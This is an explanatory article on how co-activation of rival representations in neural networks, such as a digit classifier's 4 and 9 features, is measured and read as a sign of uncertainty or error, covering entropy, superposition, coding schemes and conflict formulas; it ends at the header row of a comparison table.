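# Competing activation patterns in neural networks as signs of uncertainty or error

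## What it means for activation patterns to compete

A neural network turns an input into an answer by passing numbers, called activations, through many simple connected elements. For most inputs, the activations resemble the pattern that usually goes with one answer. Activation patterns compete when parts of the patterns for two or more incompatible answers appear together. Researchers have looked for this competition in models of how brains choose, image classifiers, memory networks and language models, mostly in the hope that it marks doubtful or wrong answers. The work is spread across separate groups that define competition by different formulas, so values from different studies can't be compared directly.

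### A digit between 4 and 9

A handwritten 4 whose open top has nearly closed can look like a 9 with a squarish loop. Image classifiers have long confused the two. In *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012), mix-ups between 4s and 9s were the most common error on the digits of a large handwriting collection. The classifier in *A Sobel-Gradient MLP Baseline for Handwritten Character Recognition* (2025) labels 98.54% of test digits correctly but still mistakes some 4s for 9s and vice versa, probably because their outlines are similar and one small stroke can determine the label.

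A neural network is made of *units*. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and outputs one number, its *activation*. Units are arranged in *layers*, and each layer feeds the next. In a digit classifier, the input layer holds the brightness of the pixels, the output layer has one unit for each of the ten digits, and the layers in between are called *hidden layers*. An *activation pattern* is the set of activations in one layer, or in the whole network, for one input. A *candidate representation* is a pattern, or part of one, that stands for a possible answer.

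The output units produce ten scores, and a formula called the *softmax* turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all ten. Suppose the nearly closed 4 gets a score of 3.0 for 4, 2.6 for 9 and −1 for every other digit. The softmax then assigns 0.55 to 4, 0.37 to 9 and 0.01 to each of the other eight. *Entropy* measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 bits when one digit has all the probability, 1 bit when two digits share it equally and about 3.3 bits when all ten do. In this example, the entropy is about 1.5 bits.

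However, the softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Adding the same amount to all ten leaves the probabilities unchanged, so high scores for both 4 and 9 can give the same output as low scores for both. This is one reason to look at the hidden layers.

In *Categorical Perception*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2020) measured how a network's hidden activation pattern changes as an image of a 4 gradually becomes a 9. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 units on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. To make a smooth series of images from a real 4 to a real 9, they used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it, and moved in small steps from the code of the 4 to the code of the 9. Averaging the pixels would only have laid one digit over the other. For each pair of neighbouring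 images, they measured how much the direction of the hidden pattern changed. Before training, it changed by roughly the same amount at every step. After training, the change peaked where the network's answer switched from 4 to 9, and the division was more marked in the second hidden layer than in the first.

A trained network's pattern changes unevenly from one digit to the other. Most of the series sits close to a 4 pattern or a 9 pattern, and the in-between patterns occupy a narrow stretch. The distances do not show what an in-between pattern consists of. It might contain recognisable pieces of both candidates, or it might resemble neither.

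In *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture*, Mostafa and Mondal (2021) compared the 50 units in a layer with the highest average activation for each digit. In the first hidden layer, 4 and 9 shared 28 of these units early in training and 24 at the end, more than any other pair, while 0 and 1 shared one early on and none at the end. Mostafa and Mondal describe the shared units as exclusive to each pair, but the counts for a single digit add up to well over 50, so they must include units shared with other digits too. Even a clear 4 will therefore tend to activate many of the units that a 9 activates.

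Because single units are a loose guide, many researchers work with *features* instead. The pattern in a layer of 256 units is a point in a 256-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space that represents a property of the input or of the coming output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the colour red and a left-facing curve as examples of properties that would each have their own unit in an ideal classifier. In real networks, a feature is often a combination of many units.

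### Co-activation, conflict, uncertainty and error

*Co-activation* means that two or more units, features or candidate representations are active for the same input. Nearly every input produces it. For example, a picture of a tomato should activate the features for red and round, and both are correct. *Conflict* is co-activation of candidates that cannot all be right, such as the features for 4 and 9 when the input is a single digit. Whether the candidates can all be right depends on the question as much as on the network, and the activations alone don't show whether two patterns are exclusive.

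It can be hard to say whether two activation patterns compete, because the answer may depend on the task. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection for training classifiers, show several objects, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the labels of all of them as plausible. A network with features active for two objects in such a photograph has represented it correctly. The two labels exclude each other only because the task allows one, which the softmax enforces by making the probabilities of all labels sum to 1. The same problem arises with some artificial digits. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) includes a generated image in which a 0 and the upper bar of a 7 are both plainly visible. "0 and 7" is a fair description of the ink, but the two conflict when the task is to name a single digit.

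Faint co-activation may also be an artefact of how a network stores features. Elhage and colleagues studied superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so one active feature makes others look slightly active. If the direction for 9 overlaps the direction for 4 by 0.2, a pattern containing the 4 feature at strength 1 and no 9 feature gives a reading of 0.2 for 9. Before claiming that 4 and 9 are in conflict, researchers therefore need to compare the reading for 9 with the one that clear 4s produce. Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks with artificial data and were cautious about extending it to large ones. The kind of code a network uses also affects whether anyone can detect part of one candidate's pattern inside another's.

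*Uncertainty* is how far the available evidence leaves the answer open. *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (Krotov and Hopfield, 2017) gives good reason to doubt that a tie inside a network always indicates uncertainty of this sort. The study used several networks trained to recognise digits, which differed in an exponent, n, that controls how strongly the best-matching stored patterns outweigh the rest. All had test errors between 1.4% and 1.8%. Krotov and Hopfield altered clean digits little by little until a network's first and second choices tied exactly. At n = 2 or 3, the altered images looked like the original digit with some speckle. At n = 30, they looked like two digits blended together, or like one digit with the ghost of another. Although the tie was exact in every network, a person would call only the n = 30 images ambiguous. The n = 30 network also labelled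 97% of the speckled images correctly, so those images still contained evidence for the right answer.

*Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (2026), which studies models that take in both images and text, distinguishes objective conflict, a contradiction present in the input, from effective conflict, a contradiction active in the model's internal state at a given step. The input alone is not enough to determine whether or when a contradiction becomes active in the model.

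An *error* is a mismatch between the network's answer and the label, so whether an answer is an error depends on how the label was assigned. MNIST labels record what the writer meant. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, note that a digit meant as a 7 counts as a 7 even if most observers see a 1. If our writer closes the top of the 4 completely, a network may produce a 9 pattern without conflict and give the same answer as every human reader, but that answer is an error because the label is 4. If the top is only half closed, the network may produce strong conflict and still answer 4, which is correct.

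### Ambiguous input and missing knowledge

Evidence for an answer can be inconclusive for two reasons. The input may be ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), or the network may not have learned enough about inputs of that kind (epistemic uncertainty). *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by whether more training data would reduce them. Training on similar examples reduces epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't make an ambiguous digit any less ambiguous.

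A network can be uncertain about a digit both because it resembles another digit and because few like it appeared in training. *Getting a CLUE* (2020) altered MNIST so that closed fours and sevens with a dash were rare in training, and the network then showed high uncertainty from lack of knowledge on both shapes. A closed 4 also resembles a 9, so it may be uncertain for both reasons.

Mukhoti and colleagues built a test to distinguish uncertainty due to ambiguity from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes its three sets of pictures: clean MNIST digits, which should give low uncertainty; generated digits that lie between two classes, which should give uncertainty from ambiguity; and clothing that the network never saw in training, which should give uncertainty from lack of knowledge. Softmax entropy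 separated clean digits from ambiguous ones, but it was arbitrary on clothing. Networks with the same training data could give low, medium or high entropy for the same picture. The density of training examples around the hidden pattern identified the clothing when the network's feature space was suitably constrained, but it could not separate clean digits from ambiguous ones.

Conflict arises when an input contains evidence for more than one answer, as an ambiguous digit does. An image of a shirt contains no evidence for any digit, but scattered activity in several digit features might be mistaken for conflict. *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore measures conflict separately from ignorance, or lack of support, at each layer. Across four sets of test cases, ignorance tended to fall with depth while conflict rose.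 If that trend is general, a conflict value is hard to interpret without knowing what is usual for that layer.

A single uncertainty score for a whole image can also hide which labels are uncertain. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) computes uncertainty separately for each label. For one MNIST image, it finds almost no uncertainty from lack of knowledge about the label 7, but some about 4 and 9.

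Images generated to be ambiguous are a convenient but fairly rough test, because people don't always find them ambiguous. Pavlovic and colleagues recruited 480 people to answer yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits, with about six people per image. On a sample of the ambiguous digits made by Mukhoti and colleagues, the annotators' majority answer differed from the generating method's label for about a third of the images, and the annotators agreed completely on 19.48% of them. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* reports a similar failure among its clothing images, where most people would take one supposed blend for an ordinary ankle boot.

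### Confidence, calibration and AUROC

*Confidence* is a network's assigned or stated probability that its answer is right. For a classifier, it is usually the largest softmax probability, 0.55 in the example above. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the success rate. If a network classifies 100 digits with confidence 0.8, it is well calibrated at that level if 80 answers are right and overconfident if 60 are.

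*AUROC* measures how well a score ranks cases, whatever its scale. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the score is conflict, the positive cases are two wrong answers with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the negative cases are three right answers with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

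A network's confidence can rank right answers above wrong ones without being well calibrated, and it can be well calibrated without ranking them. A network that assigns 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly overconfident about its mistakes. If a network instead assigns 0.9 to every answer and is right nine times in ten, it is calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the mistakes.

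What an AUROC measures also depends on which cases count as positive. Mukhoti and colleagues report an AUROC of about 0.94 for softmax entropy in a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, but the positive cases are unfamiliar pictures of house numbers. The figure does not directly measure how well entropy detects wrong answers on familiar material.

### Three claims about conflict

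Researchers make claims of quite different strength about competing patterns, and they often use evidence for a weaker claim to support a stronger one.

The claim that **conflict accompanies uncertainty** needs a correlation between conflict and a measure of ambiguity or ignorance that doesn't depend on the network's activations, such as human doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues trained a small image network on the annotators' full spread of answers and found a rank correlation of −0.70 between the network's probability for the true digit and the share of people who were unsure at least once. The correlation weakened to −0.47 when the network was trained on only the majority answer. These are output probabilities, however, and a claim about conflict needs the same comparison for hidden patterns. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) comes closer. It pairs a picture with a contradictory text, varies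 how hard each is to read, and counts how often the favoured answer switches from one layer to the next. It links the switching to cases where the uncertainty of one source relative to the other is close to the model's balance point, at which the model follows the picture about as often as the text. If a model has a built-in leaning towards one source, the two may not be equally uncertain at that point. This result ties internal competition to uncertainty, but varying the input cannot show how the switching itself affects the answer.

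Conflict predicts error if it tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones on held-out cases, meaning cases used neither to train the network nor to tune the measure. *Coloring the Black Box* (2019) shows why the cases must be held out. It trains a second network to estimate a classifier's expected error from its hidden activation patterns, and it assumes that training and validation errors are similar in size. A classifier that has memorised its training images breaks that assumption, because its patterns on those images are associated with a higher success rate than it will achieve on new ones. Even if conflict predicts error on held-out cases, it may add nothing if softmax confidence would have found the same mistakes.

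Testing whether **conflict causes error** requires changing the activity inside the network while keeping the image the same, then seeing whether the answer changes. Even a strong correlation is not enough, because the nearly closed top of our 4 can produce both the conflict and the wrong answer. For a 4 misread as a 9, an experimenter could turn down the 9 feature in a hidden layer and, as a control, turn down an unrelated feature by the same amount. If only the first change restores the 4, the 9 feature contributed to the mistake. This would not show that co-activation was to blame, since the same treatment might also correct a 4 that had activated the 9 pattern without any conflict. The experimenter would have to compare mistakes with and without conflict, and also count how many genuine 9s the treatment makes the network misread.

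## Three kinds of internal code, and whether rivals can be told apart in them

To turn down the 9 pattern inside a misread 4, an experimenter first has to find it, and how easy that is depends on how the layer encodes digits. In a *shared candidate code*, many inputs of one kind reuse the same pattern, so a researcher can learn the usual patterns for 4 and 9 and look for parts of both in a new input's pattern. In a *fully distributed code*, each item's pattern spans all or most units and no unit belongs to one item, so two mixed patterns can be impossible to separate. A *unique code* is an on/off pattern that only one training example produces, so there is no standard 4 pattern to look for. The kind of code depends partly on how a researcher reads the layer, since two images that turn on the same units at different strengths share a pattern only if strength is ignored.

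### Localist and distributed coding

Two competing categories are easiest to tell apart when each has its own unit. Masquelier and Kheradpisheh (2018), in *Optimal localist and distributed coding of spatiotemporal spike patterns through STDP and coincidence detection*, call this *localist* coding. Each unit responds maximally to one category, so that unit alone shows whether the category is present. In *distributed* coding, each unit responds to several categories, and only a combination of units identifies one. A layer with ten interchangeable units for the digit 9 is still localist, because the distinction depends on how many categories each unit responds to.

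A classifier's output layer is localist by design, because it has one unit per category and training pushes each unit to respond most to its own category. The hidden layers can develop any code that works. In the image classifiers that Masquelier and Kheradpisheh review, some hidden units responded to one kind of object and others to several.

With four localist units, the candidates are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. If several are active together, we can still tell which ones, because each of the 16 possible on/off patterns corresponds to exactly one set of candidates.

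### The superposition catastrophe

Now suppose the same four units use two-unit patterns: A = 1100, B = 0011, C = 1010 and D = 0101. Activating A and B together gives 1111, but so does activating C and D together. Adding the activations, instead of only recording which units are on, doesn't help, since both sums are 1111. Someone who sees this pattern can tell that more than one candidate is active but not which ones. The other four pairs can still be identified. For example, A with C turns on the units 1110, which no other pair does.

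This loss of identity is called the *superposition catastrophe* (von der Malsburg, 1986, cited in Bowers et al., 2014). Bowers, Vankov and colleagues argue in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014) that it may explain why some neurons in the cortex respond to only one thing. Their reasoning is that short-term memory has to hold several words or faces at once, and distributed patterns are often ambiguous when mixed. They trained a recurrent network, one whose hidden units feed back into themselves, to represent several words at once over the same units. The network developed units for single letters and words, and the number of these units grew with the number of words it had to hold.

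Bowers, Vankov and colleagues followed up in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015) by testing when the need to hold several items at once produces such units. Their network had 200 hidden units and learned to repeat three-letter words built from 10 beginnings, 10 vowels and 10 endings, for 1,000 possible words. They varied the size of the training vocabulary and whether they presented words singly or in lists of up to nine, then tested the network on words that weren't in its training.

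| Training | Vocabulary | Success on new words | Hidden code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 81% | Distributed |
| Single words | 300 | 100% | Distributed |
| Lists | 30 | Very poor | Distributed |
| Lists | 300 | Excellent | Many single-letter units |

The network trained on lists from the small vocabulary recalled familiar words well despite its distributed code. Bowers and colleagues think it did this by guessing the most likely familiar words, an explanation Botvinick and Plaut had given for an earlier model. In the four-unit example, a network trained often on A with B and never on C with D could read 1111 as A with B and usually be right, but it would fail when given C with D. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fitted each mixture for guessing to work, and the network developed letter units instead.

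Bowers and colleagues identified those units by measuring the smallest gap between a unit's activation for words with a given letter and its activation for words without it. Units covering 14 of the 30 letters and vowel groups had gaps above 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. Units with a gap above 0.1 appeared only after training on lists from the large vocabulary.

They also switched off the selective units one at a time. Removing a unit that became active for its letter made the network fail on about 25% of the words containing that letter and almost none of the others. However, selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. Removing a unit with a selectivity of 0.42 for the letter i made the network fail on every word containing i, while removing another i unit with a selectivity of 0.99 caused no failures on those words, perhaps because the first unit could compensate for its loss.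 Even a unit that shows almost perfectly whether a candidate is present may therefore have little effect on the answer.

A digit classifier receives one digit at a time and gives one label, so its training is closer to the single-word training than to the list training. If the result carries over, this training would do little to keep a 4 and a 9 separable when both are active in the classifier's hidden layers. But the result comes from small recurrent networks working on strings of letters, and selective units can also arise without list training. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) looked for such units in simple networks without feedback. Selectivity increased with training, but the number of selective codes stopped changing once a network reached 100% accuracy.

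*On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support cognitive superposition*, a position paper, describes a further difficulty for standard deep networks. When two internal representations are active at once, the output combines elements of both, like a picture of one object morphing into another. The result is a new item that may not show it came from two.

The catastrophe is much less severe for long random codes. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) works out how accurately items can be recovered from the sum of their codes. When the sum contains many items, accuracy depends on the ratio of units to items. Suppose each candidate is a random list of 1,000 values, each +1 or −1, and a layer holds the sum of two lists. To test for a candidate, a researcher multiplies its list by the layer's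 pattern unit by unit and adds up the results. A candidate that is present scores 1,000, give or take about 32, while an absent one scores 0, give or take about 45. Two rivals are therefore easy to detect, even though every unit takes part in every code.

That test needs a list of all the candidates' codes, and it assumes that the layer adds them. Neither condition is guaranteed when a trained classifier receives an ambiguous image. Distributed coding alone doesn't make rivals impossible to tell apart. Much depends on how many units there are, how the patterns combine and whether the researcher knows which patterns to look for.

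### Counting hypotheses in a sparse code

In a *sparse* distributed code, each item activates a small share of the units, and the patterns for different items can overlap. *Sparsey* (Rinkus, 2016) models the visual cortex with such codes and includes an explicit count of competing hypotheses. Each module contains several groups of cells, with one active cell per group. A module with four groups of four cells has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible codes, whereas a localist module of the same size would have 16. A module can store only some of its possible codes reliably.

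Sparsey gives similar inputs overlapping codes. In an illustration with seven groups, activating the whole code for A also activates four of the seven cells in B's code and three of the seven in C's. Rinkus interprets these fractions as the relative likelihoods of the stored hypotheses. They would be a misleading measure of conflict, because even a perfectly clear A activates four-sevenths of B's code. Similarly, a clear 4 in an ordinary digit classifier activates the many units it shares with 9.

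Sparsey counts competing hypotheses using each cell's support before the module chooses its winners. Support runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the current input matches the cell's learned connections. Sparsey counts the cells in each group whose support exceeds a threshold such as 0.95, averages the counts over the groups and rounds the average to the nearest whole number.

For example, a module learns the sequences ABC and DBE, and stores one code for B after A and another for B after D. If it then receives B with nothing before it, both codes fit equally well, so two cells in each group have full support and the count is 2. The module picks one of the two at random in each group, which produces a mixture of the codes. If C comes next, the cells for C in ABC receive only half the input they received during learning, and the module would otherwise treat a familiar sequence as new. Doubling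 the signals from the mixed code restores the usual input and lets the module recognise ABC.

In the general formula, the boost is the number of competing hypotheses raised to a power such as 0.7, because their codes tend to overlap more as the number grows. Two hypotheses give a boost of about 1.6. When the number exceeds a limit of three or four, Rinkus calls the module "muddled", and Sparsey ignores its signals.

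A count taken after the winners are picked can miss the competition. If the module has four groups and picks each winner by a fair coin toss, all four winners will come from the same code one time in eight. The final pattern would then look like a clear case of one hypothesis, although the evidence was evenly split.

The count can also miss a weaker rival. If one hypothesis has support of 1.0 and another 0.9, only the first passes a threshold of 0.95. A count of 2 doesn't mean Sparsey has made a mistake. B belongs to two sequences, and keeping both active allows the next item to determine which one is correct.

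### Patterns that belong to one example

Many networks use units that output zero when their total input is negative and pass on positive totals unchanged. A researcher can therefore record each unit as on or off and treat the resulting pattern as a code for the image. *Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) did this for whole networks. If n images produce m different codes, the *redundancy ratio* is (n − m)/n, so 100 images with 97 codes have a ratio of 0.03. The ratio was close to zero for most of the trained networks in the study, so nearly every training image had its own code.

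He and colleagues also classified images by finding the most similar codes and using their labels, a method called nearest-neighbour classification. Its accuracy was between 98.59% and 99.49% on the codes of five large image networks trained on MNIST. Images of the same digit evidently had similar codes, though hardly ever identical ones. For simpler networks trained on small colour photographs, accuracy was only around 50%, similar to the test accuracy on the raw images.

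Training improved this grouping, but even an untrained network gave almost every MNIST image its own code, so a unique code does not prove that the network has memorised the image. Classification from the untrained network's codes was poor. Uniqueness also depended on the network's width and the kind of input. Very narrow networks gave many digits the same code, and a trained digit network given random noise produced fewer than a fifth as many codes as images.

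A unique code can still lie between two classes. Suppose clear 4s have codes close to 11110000 and clear 9s have codes close to 00001111. A new image may be the only one with the code 11001100, but that code shares two active units with each typical code and differs from each in four places. The code 00000000 also differs from each in four places but shares no active units with either, so equal distance from two classes is not enough to show co-activation.

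In a layer of unique codes, a researcher can check whether the nearest training images are a mix of 4s and 9s. The accuracy of nearest-neighbour classification doesn't reveal this, because it depends only on the winning label. An even split among the neighbours would be a sign of uncertainty, but it wouldn't show which parts of the pattern belong to each digit.

In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) followed up earlier work by Davel and others by recording on/off codes separately for each layer. They used 55,000 MNIST training images and networks with up to ten hidden layers. In ten-layer networks with 100 units per layer, the average number of different codes fell from 54,739 in layer 1 to 26,357 in layer 3, 900 in layer 5 and 196 in layer 10.

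By the last hidden layer, most images used one of a few common codes. Mouton and Davel kept only the roughly 15 codes that at least 1,000 training images shared, and used them to build a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about which units were on. The tree classified 95.75% of test images correctly, compared with 97.81% for a tree built from all the codes. These common codes are close to shared candidate codes, and a researcher could compare a doubtful digit with them. But because there are so few, a doubtful 4 might receive a common 4 or 9 code, with no trace of the other digit.

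In narrower networks, images of different digits sometimes shared a code. In the fifth layer of a network with 20 units per layer, four oddly written 5s had exactly the same code as 3,221 images of 3s. This code is an ordinary one for 3s and doesn't distinguish the four 5s from them, so it would be wrong to describe it as co-activation of 3 and 5. Anyone who found conflict in the four 5s would also have to find it in all the 3s.

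The network did distinguish the four 5s from the 3s, since Mouton and Davel trained all their networks until they labelled every training image correctly. The 5s must therefore have differed from the 3s in the strength of their activations, which the on/off codes did not record. In the networks with 100 units per layer, different digits never shared a code in any layer, so the overlap was probably due to the small number of units.

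### Composition, superposition and interference

Researchers use "distributed representation" for two different arrangements. *Distributed Representations*, an informal note (Olah, 2023), distinguishes them using Thorpe's (1989) example of coloured shapes. In *composition*, units represent independent properties, so a red circle activates one unit for red and another for circle. The other arrangement is superposition, described earlier. In its extreme form, four on/off units can give each of 16 coloured shapes its own pattern, but no single unit then represents a colour or a shape.

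A compositional code relies on units being active together without conflict, as red and round are for a tomato, but it can become ambiguous when there are two objects. A red circle with a blue square activates the same units as a red square with a blue circle: red, blue, circle and square. The code shows which colours and shapes are present, but not which colour goes with which shape. Olah notes that a code with a separate unit for each coloured shape can represent any set of them.

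A layer with m on/off units can represent m features that combine freely, or up to 2 to the power m items that never occur together, but it cannot fully do both. Between these extremes, networks can use superposition when only a few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that the densest codes suit a network that represents only one item at a time.

This makes conflict harder to study. When each training image has one label, digits never occur together, so a network can store their features in overlapping directions. Conflict is the unusual case in which two of these features are active at once, which is when overlapping directions are hardest to tell apart.

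Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores features for five digits as directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. If only the feature for 4 is active, at strength 1, each neighbouring direction gives a reading of 0.31. Such false readings from overlapping directions are called *interference*.

If the two neighbours of 4 are active at strength 1 and the 4 feature itself is inactive, the reading for 4 is 0.62, while each active neighbour reads only 0.19 because the two partly cancel. Two other digits are competing, but the layer seems to favour 4. Networks with many dimensions have room for directions that overlap much less, so this example exaggerates the likely size of the effect.

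Elhage and colleagues measure a feature's overlap with the others by projecting each of them onto its direction and adding the squares. A value of 1 or more means some group of other features can activate the direction as strongly as the feature itself. The value is 1.5 for each of the five directions on the circle. The small networks in their study learned to subtract a little from each reading and set anything negative to zero, which removes weak interference. A researcher who reads the layer before that step may therefore record a conflict that never reaches the output.

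Overlapping responses don't prove superposition either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, distinguishes superposition from *polysemanticity*, in which a unit responds to several unrelated properties. Superposition can make units polysemantic, but so can other arrangements. The survey also warns against relying on *probes*, simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a layer's activations, or on *steering*, which changes activations along a chosen direction. Either can support the claim that a feature corresponds to a direction without showing that the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

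Probes can even find a feature that the network doesn't represent separately. In Olah's example with one unit per coloured shape, a probe could detect red by adding up the units for red circles, red squares and so on. If probes for 4 and 9 both respond to our nearly closed 4, the layer contains information related to both digits. Before calling this conflict, a researcher would have to make the usual comparison with clear digits and check that the network uses the probes' directions to choose its answer.

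## Formulas that turn co-activation into a measure of conflict

To compare conflict across inputs, a researcher has to reduce the activations of rival representations in a hidden layer, such as those for 4 and 9, to a single number. *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control* (Botvinick, Braver and colleagues, 2001) summarises the criteria that the psychologist Daniel Berlyne proposed for such a measure in 1957. Conflict should rise with the number of competing representations and with their absolute activation, and it should be greatest when their activations are equal.

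These criteria describe how conflict changes when one property changes and the others stay the same. They don't specify how much extra strength makes up for a loss of equality, so we can't use them to decide whether a strong 9 with a faint 4 involves more conflict than two moderately strong candidates. Much of the difference between later formulas is in how they rank cases like this.

Berlyne's measure multiplied entropy by the average activation of the candidates. Entropy reflects how many candidates there are and how equal their activations are, and the average reflects their strength. One drawback, which Botvinick and colleagues pointed out, is that entropy is calculated from probabilities, so a researcher must first decide how to turn activations into probabilities.

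### Energy between rival units

Botvinick and colleagues wanted to explain how a brain might detect that a task needs more attention. They defined conflict as the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations. In the models they used, units that stand for rival answers inhibit each other through negative weights, so the network's own connections show which units are incompatible. Their measure of conflict is the *energy* that Hopfield (1982) had defined for recurrent networks:

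conflict = −Σ aᵢ · aⱼ · wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of two rival units, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum runs over all pairs of rivals. Because the weight is negative, the minus sign in front makes each pair's contribution positive.

Princeton University's *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control (Botvinick et al., 2001)*, a reimplementation of one of the models, has two response units joined by weights of −2. If both units have an activation of 0.5, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × −2 = −0.5, so the conflict is 0.5. The conflict rises to 2 if both activations reach 1, and it is zero if either unit has an activation of 0. Some versions of the sum count every pair in both orders, which doubles the values without changing their ranking.

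In Hopfield's networks, energy never rises as the units update one at a time, so the network settles into states of low energy. High energy therefore means that the connections oppose the current combination of activations. But energy doesn't measure conflict alone, because active units joined by positive weights lower it. Suppose the units for 4 and 9 inhibit each other with a weight of −1, while a unit for a closed loop excites the 9 unit with a weight of +1. When all three are fully active, the 4 and 9 units add 1 to the energy and the loop and 9 units subtract 1, so the total is zero even though the 4 and 9 units still conflict. Botvinick and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring energy only in each model's output layer, where all the connections between units were inhibitory.

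The formula added no free parameters to their simulations, because the weights came unchanged from already published models. An ordinary image classifier has no connections between its ten output units, so anyone who applies the formula there must choose the weights instead of taking them from the trained network. The simplest choice is −1 for every pair. The activations must also be zero or positive, because otherwise two units at −0.5 would produce the same conflict as two units at 0.5.

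The right baseline for conflict isn't always zero. Botvinick and colleagues simulated the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a colour word. Energy rose at first even when the word and the ink agreed, because both response units were moving towards resting levels above zero. In Princeton's version, a unit whose inputs add up to zero has an output of 0.5. Two such units that inhibit each other with weights of −2 and receive no other input would settle at about 0.34 each, giving a conflict of 0.23 without any stimulus.

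### The objection to energy

Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, objects that energy can have the same value in very different situations. The product of two units' activations is 0.09 when both are 0.3, and also when one is 0.1 and the other 0.9. Nozari regards the equal pair as having the highest conflict and the unequal pair as having very low conflict. She concludes that energy works well in certain networks but is unreliable as a general measure.

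The objection applies to a study by Burle and colleagues (2008), which measured conflict as energy. Others took the study as conclusive evidence that a brain signal associated with errors does not reflect conflict. If energy gives the wrong value for unequal pairs, the study may have tested a poor formula rather than the theory behind it.

Nozari's arithmetic is correct, but her two pairs differ in total activation as well as in equality. With the total fixed at 1, energy is highest for two equal units, at 0.25, and falls to 0.09 for the pair (0.1, 0.9), as Berlyne's criterion requires. The pair (0.3, 0.3) also has an energy of 0.09, because its total is only 0.6. Energy therefore increases with equality when the total is fixed, but a higher total can offset inequality. Whether that is a fault depends on how conflict is defined. For Nozari, it means that no response is clearly ahead, so one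 much stronger response removes it. Botvinick and colleagues followed Berlyne in counting strength of activation as part of conflict.

### The gap between the top two

Nozari prefers to measure how close the activations are. She compares such a monitor to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without any information about what fire is. A small gap between activations can likewise signal a probable error even when the monitor has no access to the right answer.

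The measure goes back to a model of speech errors in *Is comprehension necessary for error detection?* by Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011). Roelofs (2020), in *Self-Monitoring in Speaking*, describes it as the difference in activation between the two most active units, where a small difference means high conflict. According to Acheson and Hagoort, this difference predicted errors well in the model's simulations.

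Burgess and Nozari (2022), in *A conflict-based model of speech error repairs in humans*, turned the gap into a score that rises with conflict:

conflict = ln(1 / |a₁ − a₂|)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two most active units, and ln is the natural logarithm. A gap of 0.8 between them gives 0.22, a gap of 0.1 gives 2.30, and a gap of 0.01 gives 4.61. An exact tie gives infinity, so in practice the formula needs an upper limit.

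Burgess and Nozari tested the score on 50,000 simulated attempts to name a picture of a cat, with "dog" as the main competitor. They compared the gap at the moment the model chose a word with the gap added up over the whole attempt. They measured how well each version separated errors from correct answers using Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. Cohen's d was 2.6 for the gap at the moment of choice and 1.5 for the accumulated gap. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, these values would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.97 and 0.86.

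One weakness of the accumulated gap is that it does not reflect changes in the lead. If "cat" leads by 0.2 for the first half and "dog" leads by 0.2 for the second, the total is the same as if "cat" had led by 0.2 throughout.

The high value for the gap at the moment of choice partly reflects how the model makes mistakes. It chooses the most active word, so it errs when random noise lifts "dog" above "cat", usually only slightly, and most errors therefore have a small gap. A classifier that has learned to treat some closed 4s as 9s could misclassify them with a large gap, and the formula would give those errors a low conflict score.

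Nozari also describes two ways to detect trouble by comparing activations over time, neither of which needs a separate copy of the right answer. A monitor could check whether the most active word at one moment is still the most active a little later, or whether the activation that a word sends to its speech sounds returns to the same word.

In his rejoinder, *On (Correctly Representing) Comprehension-Based Monitoring in Speaking*, Roelofs (2020) disputes the experimental evidence for conflict monitoring but doesn't address the arithmetic of the two pairs. He also objects to the comparisons over time, arguing that they are very sensitive to distraction from other speech because they use only activation levels. If someone nearby says "dog" while a speaker is naming a cat, the "dog" unit may become more active even though nothing has gone wrong with the naming. The same concern applies to energy,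 entropy and the gap, which also depend only on activation levels.

### Comparing the formulas

*Normalised entropy* is entropy divided by its maximum for the number of candidates, so it runs from 0 to 1. Each probability in the table is an activation divided by the total of all the activations, and energy is calculated with a weight of −1, counting each pair once. A smaller gap means more conflict, as does a larger number in the other columns.

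| Activations | Energy | Normalised entropy | Gap between top two | Entropy × average activation |
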